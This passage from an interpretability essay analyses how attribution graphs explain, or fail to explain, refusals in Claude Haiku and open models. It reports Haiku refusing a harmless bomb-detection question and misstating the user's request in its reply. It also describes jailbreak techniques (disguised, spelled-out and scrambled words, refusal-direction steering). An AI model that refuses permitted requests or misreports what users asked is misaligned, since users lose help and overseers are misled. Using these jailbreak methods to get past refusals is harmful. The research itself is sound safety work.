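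The reversal also matters for the ablations in the cleaning-products case, which used constrained patching and therefore held attention fixed. With attention fixed, suppressing the danger features made Haiku write the advertisement. If attention were free to change, the effect might be larger or smaller, or it might lead to a different conclusion, as in the "new sentence" test. The change in attention could be especially large for the Human and Assistant features, because attention at many later positions may depend on the structure of the dialogue.

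### Refusal in open models with attention frozen

Attention patterns matter more in some refusal experiments than in others. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied how steering along a refusal direction works in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They subtracted the direction to make the models comply with harmful requests and added it to make them refuse harmless ones.

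To test whether steering works by redirecting attention, they froze every attention pattern while the model wrote its reply. For each new token, they ran the model without steering, saved its attention patterns, and then ran it on the same text with steering and those patterns in place. On harmful requests, freezing the patterns lowered the share of replies that got past refusal from 80% to 74% in Gemma, from 85% to 70% in Llama and from 83% to 70% in Qwen. Averaged over harmful and harmless requests, it removed only 8.83% of the steering effect.

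The information that heads carry between positions mattered much more. When Cheng and colleagues stopped steering from affecting this information but let attention patterns change, the average loss was 64%. They also traced the connections that transmit the steering effect, and almost none of the strongest ones led into the calculation of attention scores.

These results and the Haiku jailbreak are compatible if they concern different stages of refusal. Cheng and colleagues added their vector at every token position in a middle layer, so attention didn't have to carry the signal to refuse or comply from one position to another. In the jailbreak, Haiku had to connect a word in its own reply with an earlier request, then switch from answering to refusing partway through. Freezing attention may be a reasonable simplification once a strong refusal signal exists, but a poor one for the steps that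 determine whether and when that signal forms. The experiments don't establish this division, since they used different models, prompts and kinds of intervention.

When attention is not held fixed, a strong intervention can disturb it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that steering the query side of attention shifts attention away from tokens the model needs for its task, and that this happens more often as the steering gets stronger. Activating the "make a bomb" feature at 10 times its later value could have had a similar side effect, in which case part of the refusal would come from disturbed attention. This concern would not apply in the same way to the "new sentence" test, where the researchers only removed the features.

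### Explaining where a model attends

Four months after the original papers, Kamath and colleagues published a way to fill part of this gap. An attention score multiplies the residual stream at one position with the residual stream at another. If both are sums of feature vectors, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{\,q}\, a_j^{\,k}\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms with biases and reconstruction errors}$$

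Here $a_i^{\,q}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $a_j^{\,k}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key position, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their vectors. Researchers can rank the pairs by size to see which combinations made the head attend. In the invented example, "new sentence" at the query position and the restated request at the key position would form a pair with a value of 2.

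They also need to know which heads matter. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, which they call its head loading. For an edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t \left( v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s \right) \cdot \alpha^{h}_{ts}$$

where $O_h V_h$ is what the head does to the information it carries and $\alpha^{h}_{ts}$ is how much it attends from the target's position to the source's. Between features many layers apart, information can take a vast number of routes through successive heads. To avoid this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. The price is that the effects of MLP layers are no longer linear, so the graphs lose one of the main advantages of transcoders.

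The method explained a case that the older graphs had not. In a multiple-choice question, Haiku's attention heads attended to the right option because of "correct answer" features there, helped by features indicating that a multiple-choice answer was expected. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one changed Haiku's choice. But when the researchers tried to trace how Haiku had computed these features, error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

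Another example is closer to the missing step in the jailbreak. Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow or, in a second version, red. In both versions, similar features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, so the connections alone don't explain why one answer is "Yes" and the other "No". The difference is in the attention heads, some of which attend to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't. Changing the colour features only in the input to these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". A similar set of heads might connect "make" with "bomb" in the direct request but fail to do so at the written word in the jailbreak.

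Applying the method to that failure would take an extra step, because head loadings belong to edges, and a connection that never formed has no edge. Researchers would have to identify the heads that connect the two ideas in the direct request, then examine the same heads' attention scores in the jailbreak. The refusal after the first sentence is easier to study. Researchers could change the "new sentence" features only where the relevant heads calculate their attention scores, and leave everything else in Haiku untouched. If the refusal then disappeared, the effect must depend on those heads' attention.

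Even so, attention scores are only part of the explanation. Positions compete for a fixed total of attention, so a head may attend more to one position because the scores for others fell. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores for every position, including negative contributions, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. They also found signs that heads compensate for one another. In the Aunt Sally prompt, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to change Haiku's prediction, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. Freezing attention can therefore exaggerate the effect of an intervention as well as hide it.

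The case studies by Kamath and colleagues cover induction, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and statement checking. None concerns refusal, so they don't explain the mechanism behind the "new sentence" reversal. Cheng and colleagues studied attention in refusal, but they asked how a steering vector spreads through a model, not which features make a model attend to the harmful part of a request.

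Tools for such a study now exist for smaller models. In 2024, Ge and colleagues examined which features form attention patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes Lorsa, which is trained to replace attention layers and consists of many sparsely active units. The paper combines Lorsa with transcoders to trace induction in a two-layer model. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public tool that draws attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the feature pairs that contribute to each unit's attention. Their example uses the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A researcher could use the tool to compare a direct harmful request with a disguised version, provided that such a small model treats the two differently.

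A different approach changes the model so that its attention becomes easier to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to make most attention connections unnecessary. Explaining 90% of the attribution between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary GPT-2. If this approach were used to study refusal, the findings might not apply to the original model, since the additional training could change how the model refuses. Graphs with Lorsa units have a related problem, because they approximate the attention layers as well as the MLP layers, and the units may attend for different reasons than the original heads do.

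## Two refusals whose origin the graphs could not trace

Transcoder errors, like frozen attention, can keep a graph from showing the cause of a refusal. In two further cases, Haiku refused a disguised request outright, and the graphs contain features for harmful requests or refusal. But when the researchers traced these features back towards the prompt, they mostly reached error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

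### A dangerous word spelled out with spaces

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a set of preliminary notes, includes one by Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey about a failed jailbreak. The user spells out the word "bomb" with spaces between the letters, then asks Haiku to put them together and explain how to make one. This closely resembles the successful jailbreak, which hides the word in the initials of a phrase, but Haiku refuses it immediately. Chen and Lindsey had planned to use the failed jailbreak only as a baseline. They expected it to fall between the direct request and the successful jailbreak, with Haiku closer to complying but still refusing for the usual reason.

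The graph traced back from "I" looks familiar at first:

spelled-out letters → "bomb" → bombs and weapons → harmful requests and refusals → "I"

However, the researchers found no features here specific to making a bomb, although such features are central to the graph of the direct request. An early feature on the word "make" weakly promotes one of the earliest harmful-request features, but otherwise the features for "bomb" lead straight to the harmful-request group. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation of the successful jailbreak, in which Haiku wrote "bomb" and kept answering because it had not yet represented that the user wanted to make one.

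### A harmless request that Haiku also refused

If "make" hardly matters, replacing it with "detect" should not change Haiku's decision. Chen and Lindsey tried this, and Haiku refused the harmless request too. Its reply began with almost the same sentence, which wrongly implied that the user wanted to create explosives.

They then removed the instruction to assemble the letters and simply asked how to detect the device, with the word still spelled out. Haiku refused again and suggested support for people with thoughts of violence. Haiku answers the same question in normal spelling, so the spacing was enough to turn an answer into a refusal. Together with the prompts from the earlier jailbreak study, these replies form a simple pattern:

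| How the word appears | User asks how to make one | User asks how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal spelling | Refuses | Answers |
| Spelled out with spaces | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hidden in the initials of a phrase | Starts to answer, then refuses | Answers |

Among the published refusal cases, this is the clearest example of behaviour alone confirming a prediction about new prompts. The researchers would probably not have tried the harmless version without the graph, since Haiku's reply to the harmful one looked like an ordinary refusal. The prediction could also have failed, because "make" could have influenced the refusal through error nodes, which have no inputs in a graph, without leaving a visible path.

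The test confirms only part of the graph, though. It shows that Haiku does not need the word "make" to refuse, but not that the "bomb" features lead to the refusal through the harmful-request features. Chen and Lindsey say further behavioural experiments confirmed that spelling out the word makes Haiku more likely to refuse. They give individual replies but no refusal rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

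### Why the refusal mentions creating explosives

Chen and Lindsey drew a second graph to explain Haiku's false description of the harmless request, tracing back from the word "creating" in the refusal. In this graph, the concept of a bomb combines with features that promote naming something harmful for the assistant to refuse. Once Haiku has written "I do not provide", it has to finish the sentence with something it does not provide, and help with making bombs is a plausible choice. The pressure to finish a sentence, which kept Haiku answering in the successful jailbreak, keeps it refusing here.

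To test this explanation, the researchers strongly suppressed two groups of features, setting them to −10 times their original activation.

| Group suppressed | Effect on the "say 'making'" group | What Haiku then says it does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| "say 'bomb'" | Falls to 1% | Help with identifying or detecting particular people or groups |
| "assistant refusing" | Vanishes | Help with bomb detection |

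Without the "say 'bomb'" features, Haiku still names something it would refuse, but the topic is no longer bombs. Without the "assistant refusing" features, it names the user's actual topic, which it does not normally refuse to discuss. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce two coherent endings that differ in just the way the graph suggests. The changed wording is better evidence than the percentages, because the note does not give the intervention layers and the patch may have forced part of the fall in the "say 'making'" features.

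The mention of bomb detection also suggests that Haiku had represented the user's request correctly and had not misread "detect" as "make". If so, the false description arose while Haiku was completing a refusal it had already begun. A monitor that took the sentence at face value would conclude that the user had asked for help building a bomb.

Neither suppression explains why Haiku began to refuse, because the opening words of the refusal are already part of its input by the time it reaches "creating". The experiments support only an account of how the sentence continues.

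### Where the trail ended

One possible cause of that decision is a "bomb" feature that promotes several harmful-request features. But this feature is even more active when a user asks in normal spelling how to detect a bomb, and Haiku answers that question, so the feature alone cannot be enough to cause a refusal. When Chen and Lindsey set it aside and traced the early harmful-request features back, they found mostly error nodes.

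They suggest that the spelled-out word may resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse during training. They found no direct evidence for this, such as a feature for obscured text that is active on jailbreaks in the finetuning data and excites the harmful-request features. This counts only weakly against their guess, because the error nodes could contain this concept.

Another possible explanation is that the odd spelling keeps features for safety advice inactive. In normal spelling, the question about detection might activate these features, which would inhibit the harmful-request features. Without that inhibition, the "bomb" features would be enough to cause a refusal. This explanation doesn't require a hidden signal for disguised text. The graph would miss the important difference because it leaves out inactive features by default. Comparing the features active on the two versions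 of the harmless question would be a good way to look for it.

### A scrambled request for malicious code

Ameisen and colleagues describe a worse failure. Haiku refuses a user who asks for an office macro (a small program that runs inside a document) to find and extract passwords. The user writes the first words of the request normally, then scrambles some letters and mixes capitals with lower case.

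In the graph for the scrambled request, refusal-related features are active on the tokens that open the assistant's turn, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes. The researchers conclude that the origin of the refusal features is impossible to trace. The graph for the spelled-out word led to a useful test because it showed that "bomb" mattered and "make" did not, but the graph for the scrambled request gave the researchers nothing comparable to follow up.

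Haiku may have refused because it decoded the scrambled words and detected a request for malware. Alternatively, the scrambling itself may have triggered the refusal, as the spelling seems to have done with the spelled-out word, or the word "macro" followed by unreadable text may have been enough. Researchers could compare these explanations without a graph by scrambling a harmless request for a macro in the same way. A refusal would suggest that the meaning of the scrambled words matters little, whereas an answer would suggest that Haiku had decoded at least some of them. Ameisen and colleagues report no such test and use the case only to illustrate a limitation of their method.

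"Almost all the nodes" also describes the number of error nodes, not their influence. A full graph has only one error node per layer at each token, while Haiku's transcoder has about 235 active features per token on average. If a similar number were active here, error nodes could be in the majority only if pruning had removed most of the features for having too little influence. Alternatively, few features may have been active on such strange text. Features removed by pruning could still offer clues in the unpruned graph, but features that were never active could not.

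### What an error node can show

An error node belongs to a particular layer and token, and its edges show how strongly the missing part excites or inhibits each later feature. Researchers also know the exact error vector, but not which concept it represents. The graph doesn't show which earlier features produced the missing part, even if the original model computed it entirely from familiar concepts.

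A single missing feature can therefore end a long explanation early. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking, and it is one of their reasons for using a cross-layer transcoder, whose shorter paths can break in fewer places. But shorter paths don't help when the features at their start are missing, as they were on the scrambled tokens.

An invented case shows how two different causes can produce the same graph. Suppose a user asks how to make a forged prescription and spells out "forged" with spaces. A "harmful request" feature with a threshold of 3.5 receives 2.0 from the feature "forged documents", 0.3 from the word "make", and 2.2 from an error node at the spelled-out word. Its total input is 4.5, so it becomes active and the model refuses. The 2.2 could come from either of two concepts that the transcoder failed to capture:

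- **Disguise:** the model recognises that the user has disguised a word.
- **Intent:** the model represents that the user wants to make a forgery, having combined "make" with "forged".

The graph of this prompt is identical in both cases. New prompts can still tell them apart:

| Request | Input from named nodes | Total if the error contains disguise | Total if the error contains intent |
|---|---|---|---|
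| How to make one, spelled out | 2.3 | 4.5 (refuses) | 4.5 (refuses) |
| How to detect one, spelled out | 2.0 | 4.2 (refuses) | 2.0 (answers) |
| How to detect one, normal spelling | 2.0 | 2.0 (answers) | 2.0 (answers) |

Suppressing "forged documents" on the original prompt would not distinguish the two cases. If the error stayed constant, the total would fall to 2.5 in both, and the model would stop refusing. A researcher could report a successful perturbation of the visible path and still be wrong about why the model refused. The error may also not stay constant in the original model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that the unreconstructed part changes under intervention.

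Haiku's replies about the bomb match the disguise column. Based on the behavioural tests, the cause missing from the graph probably depends on the spelling and not on an intention to make the device. "Disguise" is a loose description, because Haiku might recognise an attempt at evasion, or it might react to isolated capital letters or an unusual sequence of tokens. A further test would be to spell out a harmless word in the same way. If Haiku answered normally, the refusal would have to depend on the combination of the spelling and a dangerous word.

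### Small errors and large ones

Error nodes can matter even when their share is small. Suppose the named inputs to the "harmful request" feature add up to 3.3, the error node contributes 0.4, and the feature's threshold is 3.5. The error is only about 11% of the total, but without it the feature would not reach its threshold. A graph with a high completeness score could therefore still be missing the decisive input.

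The average reconstruction error is an even poorer guide, because a signal that matters for refusal may be a very small part of the MLP output. Conversely, a large error on a strangely written word may mostly concern letter patterns that don't affect whether the model refuses. The edges from error nodes to the refusal features are more relevant than the size of the errors, but neither published case reports the total for those edges.

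At the other extreme, error nodes can account for nearly the whole prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares a model's predictions on ten samples with those of its reconstruction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical. The average divergence was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them, a value so high that the two predictions had almost nothing in common. The paper presents this 99.997% improvement as evidence that a faithful graph needs error nodes. But error nodes guarantee a close match whatever the features do, so only the high value is informative, because it shows how little of the prediction the features could reproduce by themselves.

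### Why unusual prompts are harder to explain

Ameisen and colleagues do not find the errors on the scrambled request surprising, because the prompt is far from typical text and a transcoder is likely to do badly on input unlike its training data. They also point out that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original model's, and could then make large errors on unfamiliar prompts.

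Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested a similar idea with sparse autoencoders. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple stories without typos, then added typos to the stories. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in the layer they examined. They also combined reconstruction error and unusual feature activity into a single score, which rose on average from 527.9 to 568.7 when half the words had typos. They report that both components increase as typos become more frequent. This supports the explanation for the scrambled request, although typos are much more unusual for a model trained only on clean stories than they would be for Haiku.

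The evidence about jailbreaks is less direct. The researchers ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and identified the 100 features most correlated with success. Successful prompts activated 10.2 of these features on average, compared with 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Selecting features this way made some difference inevitable, but successful prompts also activated more features overall. The researchers did not compare reconstruction errors for the two groups.

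Extra active features crowd an attribution graph but may still have useful labels, while larger errors leave nothing to label. A jailbreak doesn't have to look strange. The example Suresh and colleagues print is in fluent English and relies on a made-up research setting. A transcoder might reconstruct such a prompt quite well, so the two failures described here are better evidence about requests with unusual spelling than about jailbreaks in general.

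### Labels drawn from too few kinds of text

The finding that the spelled-out request activated no features specific to making a bomb depends on the researchers' labels. Some features in the public graph had example texts that seemed to be specifically about making a bomb. Chen and Lindsey explain that these examples came from an open-source dataset that was too narrow. They chose their labels using a different, internal dataset.

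To show the difference, they wrote more varied prompts and measured the features' activation as a percentage of the highest activation among the public examples. One feature in the "bomb" group reached 115% on a username containing the word, 114% on a question about its slang meaning and 90% on the name of a class in computer code. A direct request for bomb-making instructions reached 89%. The feature evidently responds to the word in many settings, and not especially to requests for instructions.

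A harmful-request feature was harder to judge. None of the short prompts the researchers first tried activated it as strongly as the best public examples did. But a question about the contents of a notorious handbook reached 78% of that level, about the same as a question about making a bomb, and a question about chemical weapons reached 68%. The feature seems to cover more than bombs, though they are prominent among the dangerous requests it responds to.

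Someone who relied on the public examples would have wrongly concluded from the graph that Haiku had recognised a request to make a bomb, and would have expected it to answer the harmless question about detection. Haiku refused that question, which supports the broader labels without relying on either dataset. Chen and Lindsey recommend asking which kinds of text are missing from a feature's examples and trying new prompts by hand. They also mention automated searches for text that strongly activates a feature.

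Ameisen and colleagues list the gap between a feature's label and what the feature responds to as another major source of error in their graphs. This gap is harder to notice than reconstruction error, which appears in the graph as error nodes that mark where an explanation is missing, because a mislabelled feature looks like part of a complete explanation.

### Attempts to interpret and reduce the error

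One possible remedy is a larger dictionary, since some of the error consists of concepts for which the transcoder has no feature. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give reasons to doubt that size alone would be enough. They studied sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and asked how much of the error a linear function of the original activation could predict:

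$$x - \mathrm{SAE}(x) = Bx + r(x)$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\mathrm{SAE}(x)$ is its reconstruction, $B$ is a fitted matrix, and $r(x)$ is the remaining, nonlinear error. The linear part accounted for about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. The size of the error was even easier to predict, and larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. If the same is true of transcoders, a larger one might still have large errors on the scrambled request.

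The linear part may contain concepts that a larger autoencoder would eventually learn. The nonlinear part seems harder to reduce. In middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, as long as the number of active features did not change. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part separately, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. This modest difference is consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer features that a larger autoencoder would learn.

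In another experiment, more relevant to tracing a refusal, they tried to predict the error at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from the features of the components just before it. Such a prediction would give an error node some of the inputs it lacks in a graph, but theirs explained at most about 10% of the error. They suggest that this could already help with circuit analysis, but explaining either refusal would probably require predicting much more of the error.

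Two papers from 2025 try to reduce the error by training on a narrower range of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* describes autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B trained specifically on clinical text. Their errors were smaller than those of general-purpose autoencoders, and less of the remaining error was linearly predictable. The narrower training seems to have captured concepts that the general autoencoders missed, while leaving the error that isn't linearly predictable. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* keeps the existing autoencoder and trains a second one on its reconstruction errors in the chosen domain. The second autoencoder can add missing features without changing the old ones.

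The same approach might help with disguised requests. Researchers could train an additional transcoder on Haiku's errors over many spelled-out and scrambled prompts, both harmful and harmless, and look for a feature that responds to obscured text. The harmless prompts would be important because a transcoder trained only on jailbreaks could not separate disguise from harm, and its features would again be labelled from narrow examples. If the researchers found such a feature, they would still have to show in Haiku itself that it affects refusal.

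Researchers may also be able to learn what the errors do without first interpreting them. The post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* examines this question, starting from the error nodes in Anthropic's graphs. For the spelled-out word, researchers could copy the error vectors from the refused question about detection into the normally spelled version that Haiku answers. This would be possible but awkward, because the two spellings have different numbers of tokens. If Haiku then refused, the errors would be enough to cause the refusal, whatever they represent. Researchers could also remove the errors from the refused prompt and restore only the harmful-request features by hand. If the refusal came back, the errors would probably matter mainly because they help activate those features.

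Researchers can avoid reconstruction error by drawing the graph with the model's own neurons, which leaves nothing to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues expect that even these graphs would produce interesting insights. For the scrambled request, every contribution from the MLP layers could then be traced to a neuron, but that neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

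## How closely replacement models track their originals when both are perturbed

Error nodes show how much of a prompt's computation the transcoder failed to reconstruct, but not whether the reconstructed part reacts to changes as the original model does. Ameisen and colleagues ran three experiments to measure how much the reactions differ, covering many features at once instead of a few chosen supernodes. All three used the 18-layer research model, which never learned to refuse, so the results show how reliable the method is in general, not how well it describes refusal in Haiku.

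### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output, counted over all paths through the graph. If a feature's influence had little to do with its importance in the original model, pruning would often discard the wrong nodes. To check this, the researchers took 20 prompts, ablated every feature in turn in the original model, and measured how far the model's prediction moved. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

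$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\, \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P(t)$ and $Q(t)$ are the probabilities that two runs give to the next token $t$. Suppose "I" has a probability of 90% in one run and 50% in the other, and the same single alternative token has the rest in both. The divergence is then about 0.37.

The researchers ranked features by activation, by the direct edge to the output, and by influence, and compared each ranking with the divergence. Influence predicted the effect of an ablation best, followed by the direct edge, then activation. This supports tracing paths of several steps, because influence differs from the direct edge only by including those paths. However, the test ignores signs, so a feature that promotes refusal and one that prevents it could have the same influence and cause the same divergence.

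In the next experiment, the researchers again ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded the change in each later feature's activation as a fraction of its original value. For each pair, they compared this change with the ablated feature's influence on the later feature in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that both measures rank all pairs in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Few pairs had a large influence but little effect, or the reverse. If self-correction were widespread, with initially inactive components making up for ablated features, many pairs would have had a large influence but little effect.

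A Spearman correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variation in rank unexplained. Because it compares only ranks, it also reveals little about the size of the effects. If three links had influences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the ablations changed their targets by 1%, 2% and 90%, the correlation would be 1.

A more serious reason to discount the result is that the researchers used constrained patching, which fixed the MLP outputs from the ablated feature's layer through the next two layers. For targets in that range, the patch forces the direct effect, so some of the agreement was guaranteed. A correlation calculated only for pairs farther apart would be better evidence that the original model's own layers behave as the graph implies.

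### The same perturbation in two models

In the third experiment, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the changes in their internal activations. Without a perturbation the two models' activations match exactly, so any difference must come from how the models respond to it. The researchers froze attention in both models but let inactive features in the replacement model become active.

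They perturbed one token position at a time by adding a random direction, adding the direction that a feature's encoder reads, or changing an earlier feature. They regard the last as closest to normal operation. Random directions may fall where the model is fairly inactive, and the replacement model is most sensitive to the encoder directions.

At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones. Write $u$ for the resulting change in the original model and $v$ for the change in the replacement model. Two measures compare them:

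$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} \qquad \mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\|v-u\|^2}{\|u\|^2}$$

Cosine similarity depends only on direction, while normalized mean squared error (NMSE) also depends on size. NMSE is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a model that does not respond at all.

The invented "harmful request" feature shows why both matter. As before, its input is 5.0 and its threshold is 3.5. Suppose that the residual stream has only two dimensions and that the feature's encoder is (1, 0.5). A perturbation changes the original model's residual stream by (−0.6, −0.8). This lowers the feature's input by 1.0 to 4.0, so the feature stays active. The replacement model might respond in any of these ways:

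| Change in the replacement model | Cosine similarity | NMSE | Input to "harmful request" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 0 | 4.0 (active) |
| (−1.2, −1.6) | 1 | 1 | 3.0 (inactive) |
| (−1.0, 0.0) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 4.0 (active) |

In the second row, the change has the right direction but is twice as large as it should be, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the perturbation switches off the feature. In the third row, the direction is quite wrong, but the error doesn't affect this feature's input, so the conclusion about the feature is correct.

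One layer after the perturbation, Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and an NMSE of about 0.4. The lowest NMSE possible at that cosine similarity is 0.36, so most of the error at this point is in the direction of the change, not its size. Over further layers the direction gradually gets worse, while the errors in size grow so large that the researchers call their effect catastrophic.

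Even the agreement after one layer may look better than it is, because a change in the residual stream passes to the next layer in both models, whatever their MLP layers do. Suppose both carry forward a change of (1, 0, 0), to which the original's MLP layer adds (0, 0.5, 0) and the transcoder adds (0, 0, 0.5). These two responses are orthogonal, but the total changes have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and an NMSE of 0.4, the same as the reported values. The transcoder's real responses were probably better than this, but if the compared activations include the residual stream, we can't tell from the two averages how much better.

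### Why the agreement decays

The local replacement model keeps its error terms constant, while the neurons behind them in the original model respond to the perturbation. If both models receive the same perturbed input $x+\delta$ at layer $\ell$, their MLP outputs change by amounts that differ by

$$\Delta y^{\ell} - \Delta \hat{y}^{\ell} = \epsilon^{\ell}(x+\delta) - \epsilon^{\ell}(x)$$

The right-hand side is how much the error term would have changed if we had recalculated it. The harm here depends on how strongly the error reacts to the perturbation, not on how large it is, so the average reconstruction error doesn't tell us how well the replacement model responds to changes.

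Frozen normalization probably explains much of the error in size, as Ameisen and colleagues suspect. Each layer of the original model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before using it. A perturbation that makes the stream longer also increases this divisor, which weakens the perturbation's effect. For example, a perturbation as large as the stream and at right angles to it makes the stream 1.41 times as long. The original model's next layer then receives only 71% of the perturbation, but the local replacement model still uses the old divisor, so its next layer receives all of it.

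These mistakes compound because each layer takes the previous layer's output as input. If the replacement model exaggerated a change by 20% at every layer, the change would be 2.5 times too large after five layers and 6.2 times too large after ten. Small errors in direction can also push features across their thresholds, and those features then add something that the original model does not.

Larger transcoders reconstructed the 18-layer model's activations better, but their responses to perturbations matched the model's slightly less well in direction and had larger errors in size. Haiku's transcoder has three times as many features as the largest of these, but this result gives no reason to expect the extra features to make it more faithful.

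Because the experiment freezes attention in both models, it also cannot detect disagreement that arises from attention. In the jailbreak case, suppressing the "new sentence" features had opposite effects on refusal depending on whether attention was frozen.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Using one transcoder per layer instead of cross-layer transcoders does not clearly help. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two, the directions of the responses were broadly similar. Per-layer transcoders had a lower NMSE one layer after the intervention, but the errors of the largest ones built up slightly faster over several layers. The researchers suggest that cross-layer features may be more accurate many layers after the intervention because the paths through the replacement model are shorter.

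Cross-layer transcoders have a clear advantage in replacement score but not in these tests. A graph can have far fewer paths broken by error nodes without describing the model's responses to perturbation much better.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports preliminary evidence that, in real language models, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. A second graph of the cleaning-products refusal, built with per-layer transcoders, would therefore be a useful check. If the step from the danger features to the harmful-request features appeared in both graphs, it would be less likely to be a product of the cross-layer design.

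### Why case studies can still succeed

Perturbations in the case studies often had the expected effect, which is surprising if the two models diverge after a few layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this apparent conflict and suspect it has several causes. Their description of how they validate graphs suggests some of them.

Errors in individual features can partly cancel out across a supernode. A replacement model that makes large errors in the size of effects can still pass a test that checks only their direction. Choosing the intervention layer with the strongest effect also makes the test easier to pass, and intervening at a later layer leaves fewer layers over which the original model could depart from the graph.

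However, grouping features can hide differences in their effects. Work published in 2026 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, describes groups of cross-layer features that look alike but affect the model differently. In one example, a prompt about the colour of grass activates two features that both respond to "green" and promote related words. Convincing labels therefore don't guarantee that every member of a harmful-request supernode contributes to its effect.

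These reasons partly apply to refusal. The ablations in the cleaning-products case also targeted supernodes, and the most important result was a change in Haiku's reply, which researchers can observe without the replacement model. So the finding that the danger features affect whether Haiku refuses doesn't depend on how well the two models agree many layers later.

The path from the danger to the refusal begins with features for individual words and ends with features that promote "I", so it probably spans much of the model and depends on the graph being accurate over many layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted effects reasonably well a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers after it. A coarse test can still succeed for the reasons above, but that does not make the long path more accurate. Testing each step separately, with an intervention just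 before it, would avoid most of the accumulated error.

Edge strengths are even less certain. The results from the 18-layer model give little reason to trust the predicted size of an effect on refusal, but somewhat more reason to trust its predicted direction.

### Reconstructing activations and replacing the model

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, distinguish reconstruction from replacement. *Reconstruction* means producing the same outputs as the original MLP layer. They measure it by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always giving the average output. *Replacement* means producing the same predictions as the original model when the substitute layers run in place of the originals. They measure it by the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. By these definitions, the "replacement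 score" of an attribution graph measures reconstruction, despite its name.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a much simpler substitute, the model's own neurons with all but the most active switched off. At each token they kept between 32 and 128 neurons per layer, counting the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate units. Ameisen and colleagues had found that switching off neurons below a threshold gave worse results than transcoders on both reconstruction and replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this for Gemma 3 4B, where the sparsified neurons had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1.

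Adding a small correction, a learned linear map applied to the output of the remaining neurons, reversed the result for replacement. The KL divergence fell below the transcoders', although the FVU was still substantially higher. Further learned terms lowered the FVU but did not improve the KL divergence. The same pattern appeared across the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models tested. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but does not matter to what the model does.

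The third row of the table above shows how this is possible. An error counts in full toward FVU even if no later part of the model uses it, while a small error can have a large effect if it lies in a direction that determines which of two words the model outputs.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers trained the correction partly to lower the KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. Giving transcoders the same additional training might reduce or eliminate the neurons' advantage in replacement, but the finding that reconstruction can improve without better replacement would still hold.

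Agreement on the most likely next token is another measure of how closely a replacement model matches its original, but it is coarse. A replacement model could lower the probability of "I" from 95% to 55% and still count as a perfect match. Agreement also depends on how constrained the next token is. That may help explain the 98.7% agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, where the prompts end partway through a fixed data format. In one task, the model chooses among four commands for updating its memory.

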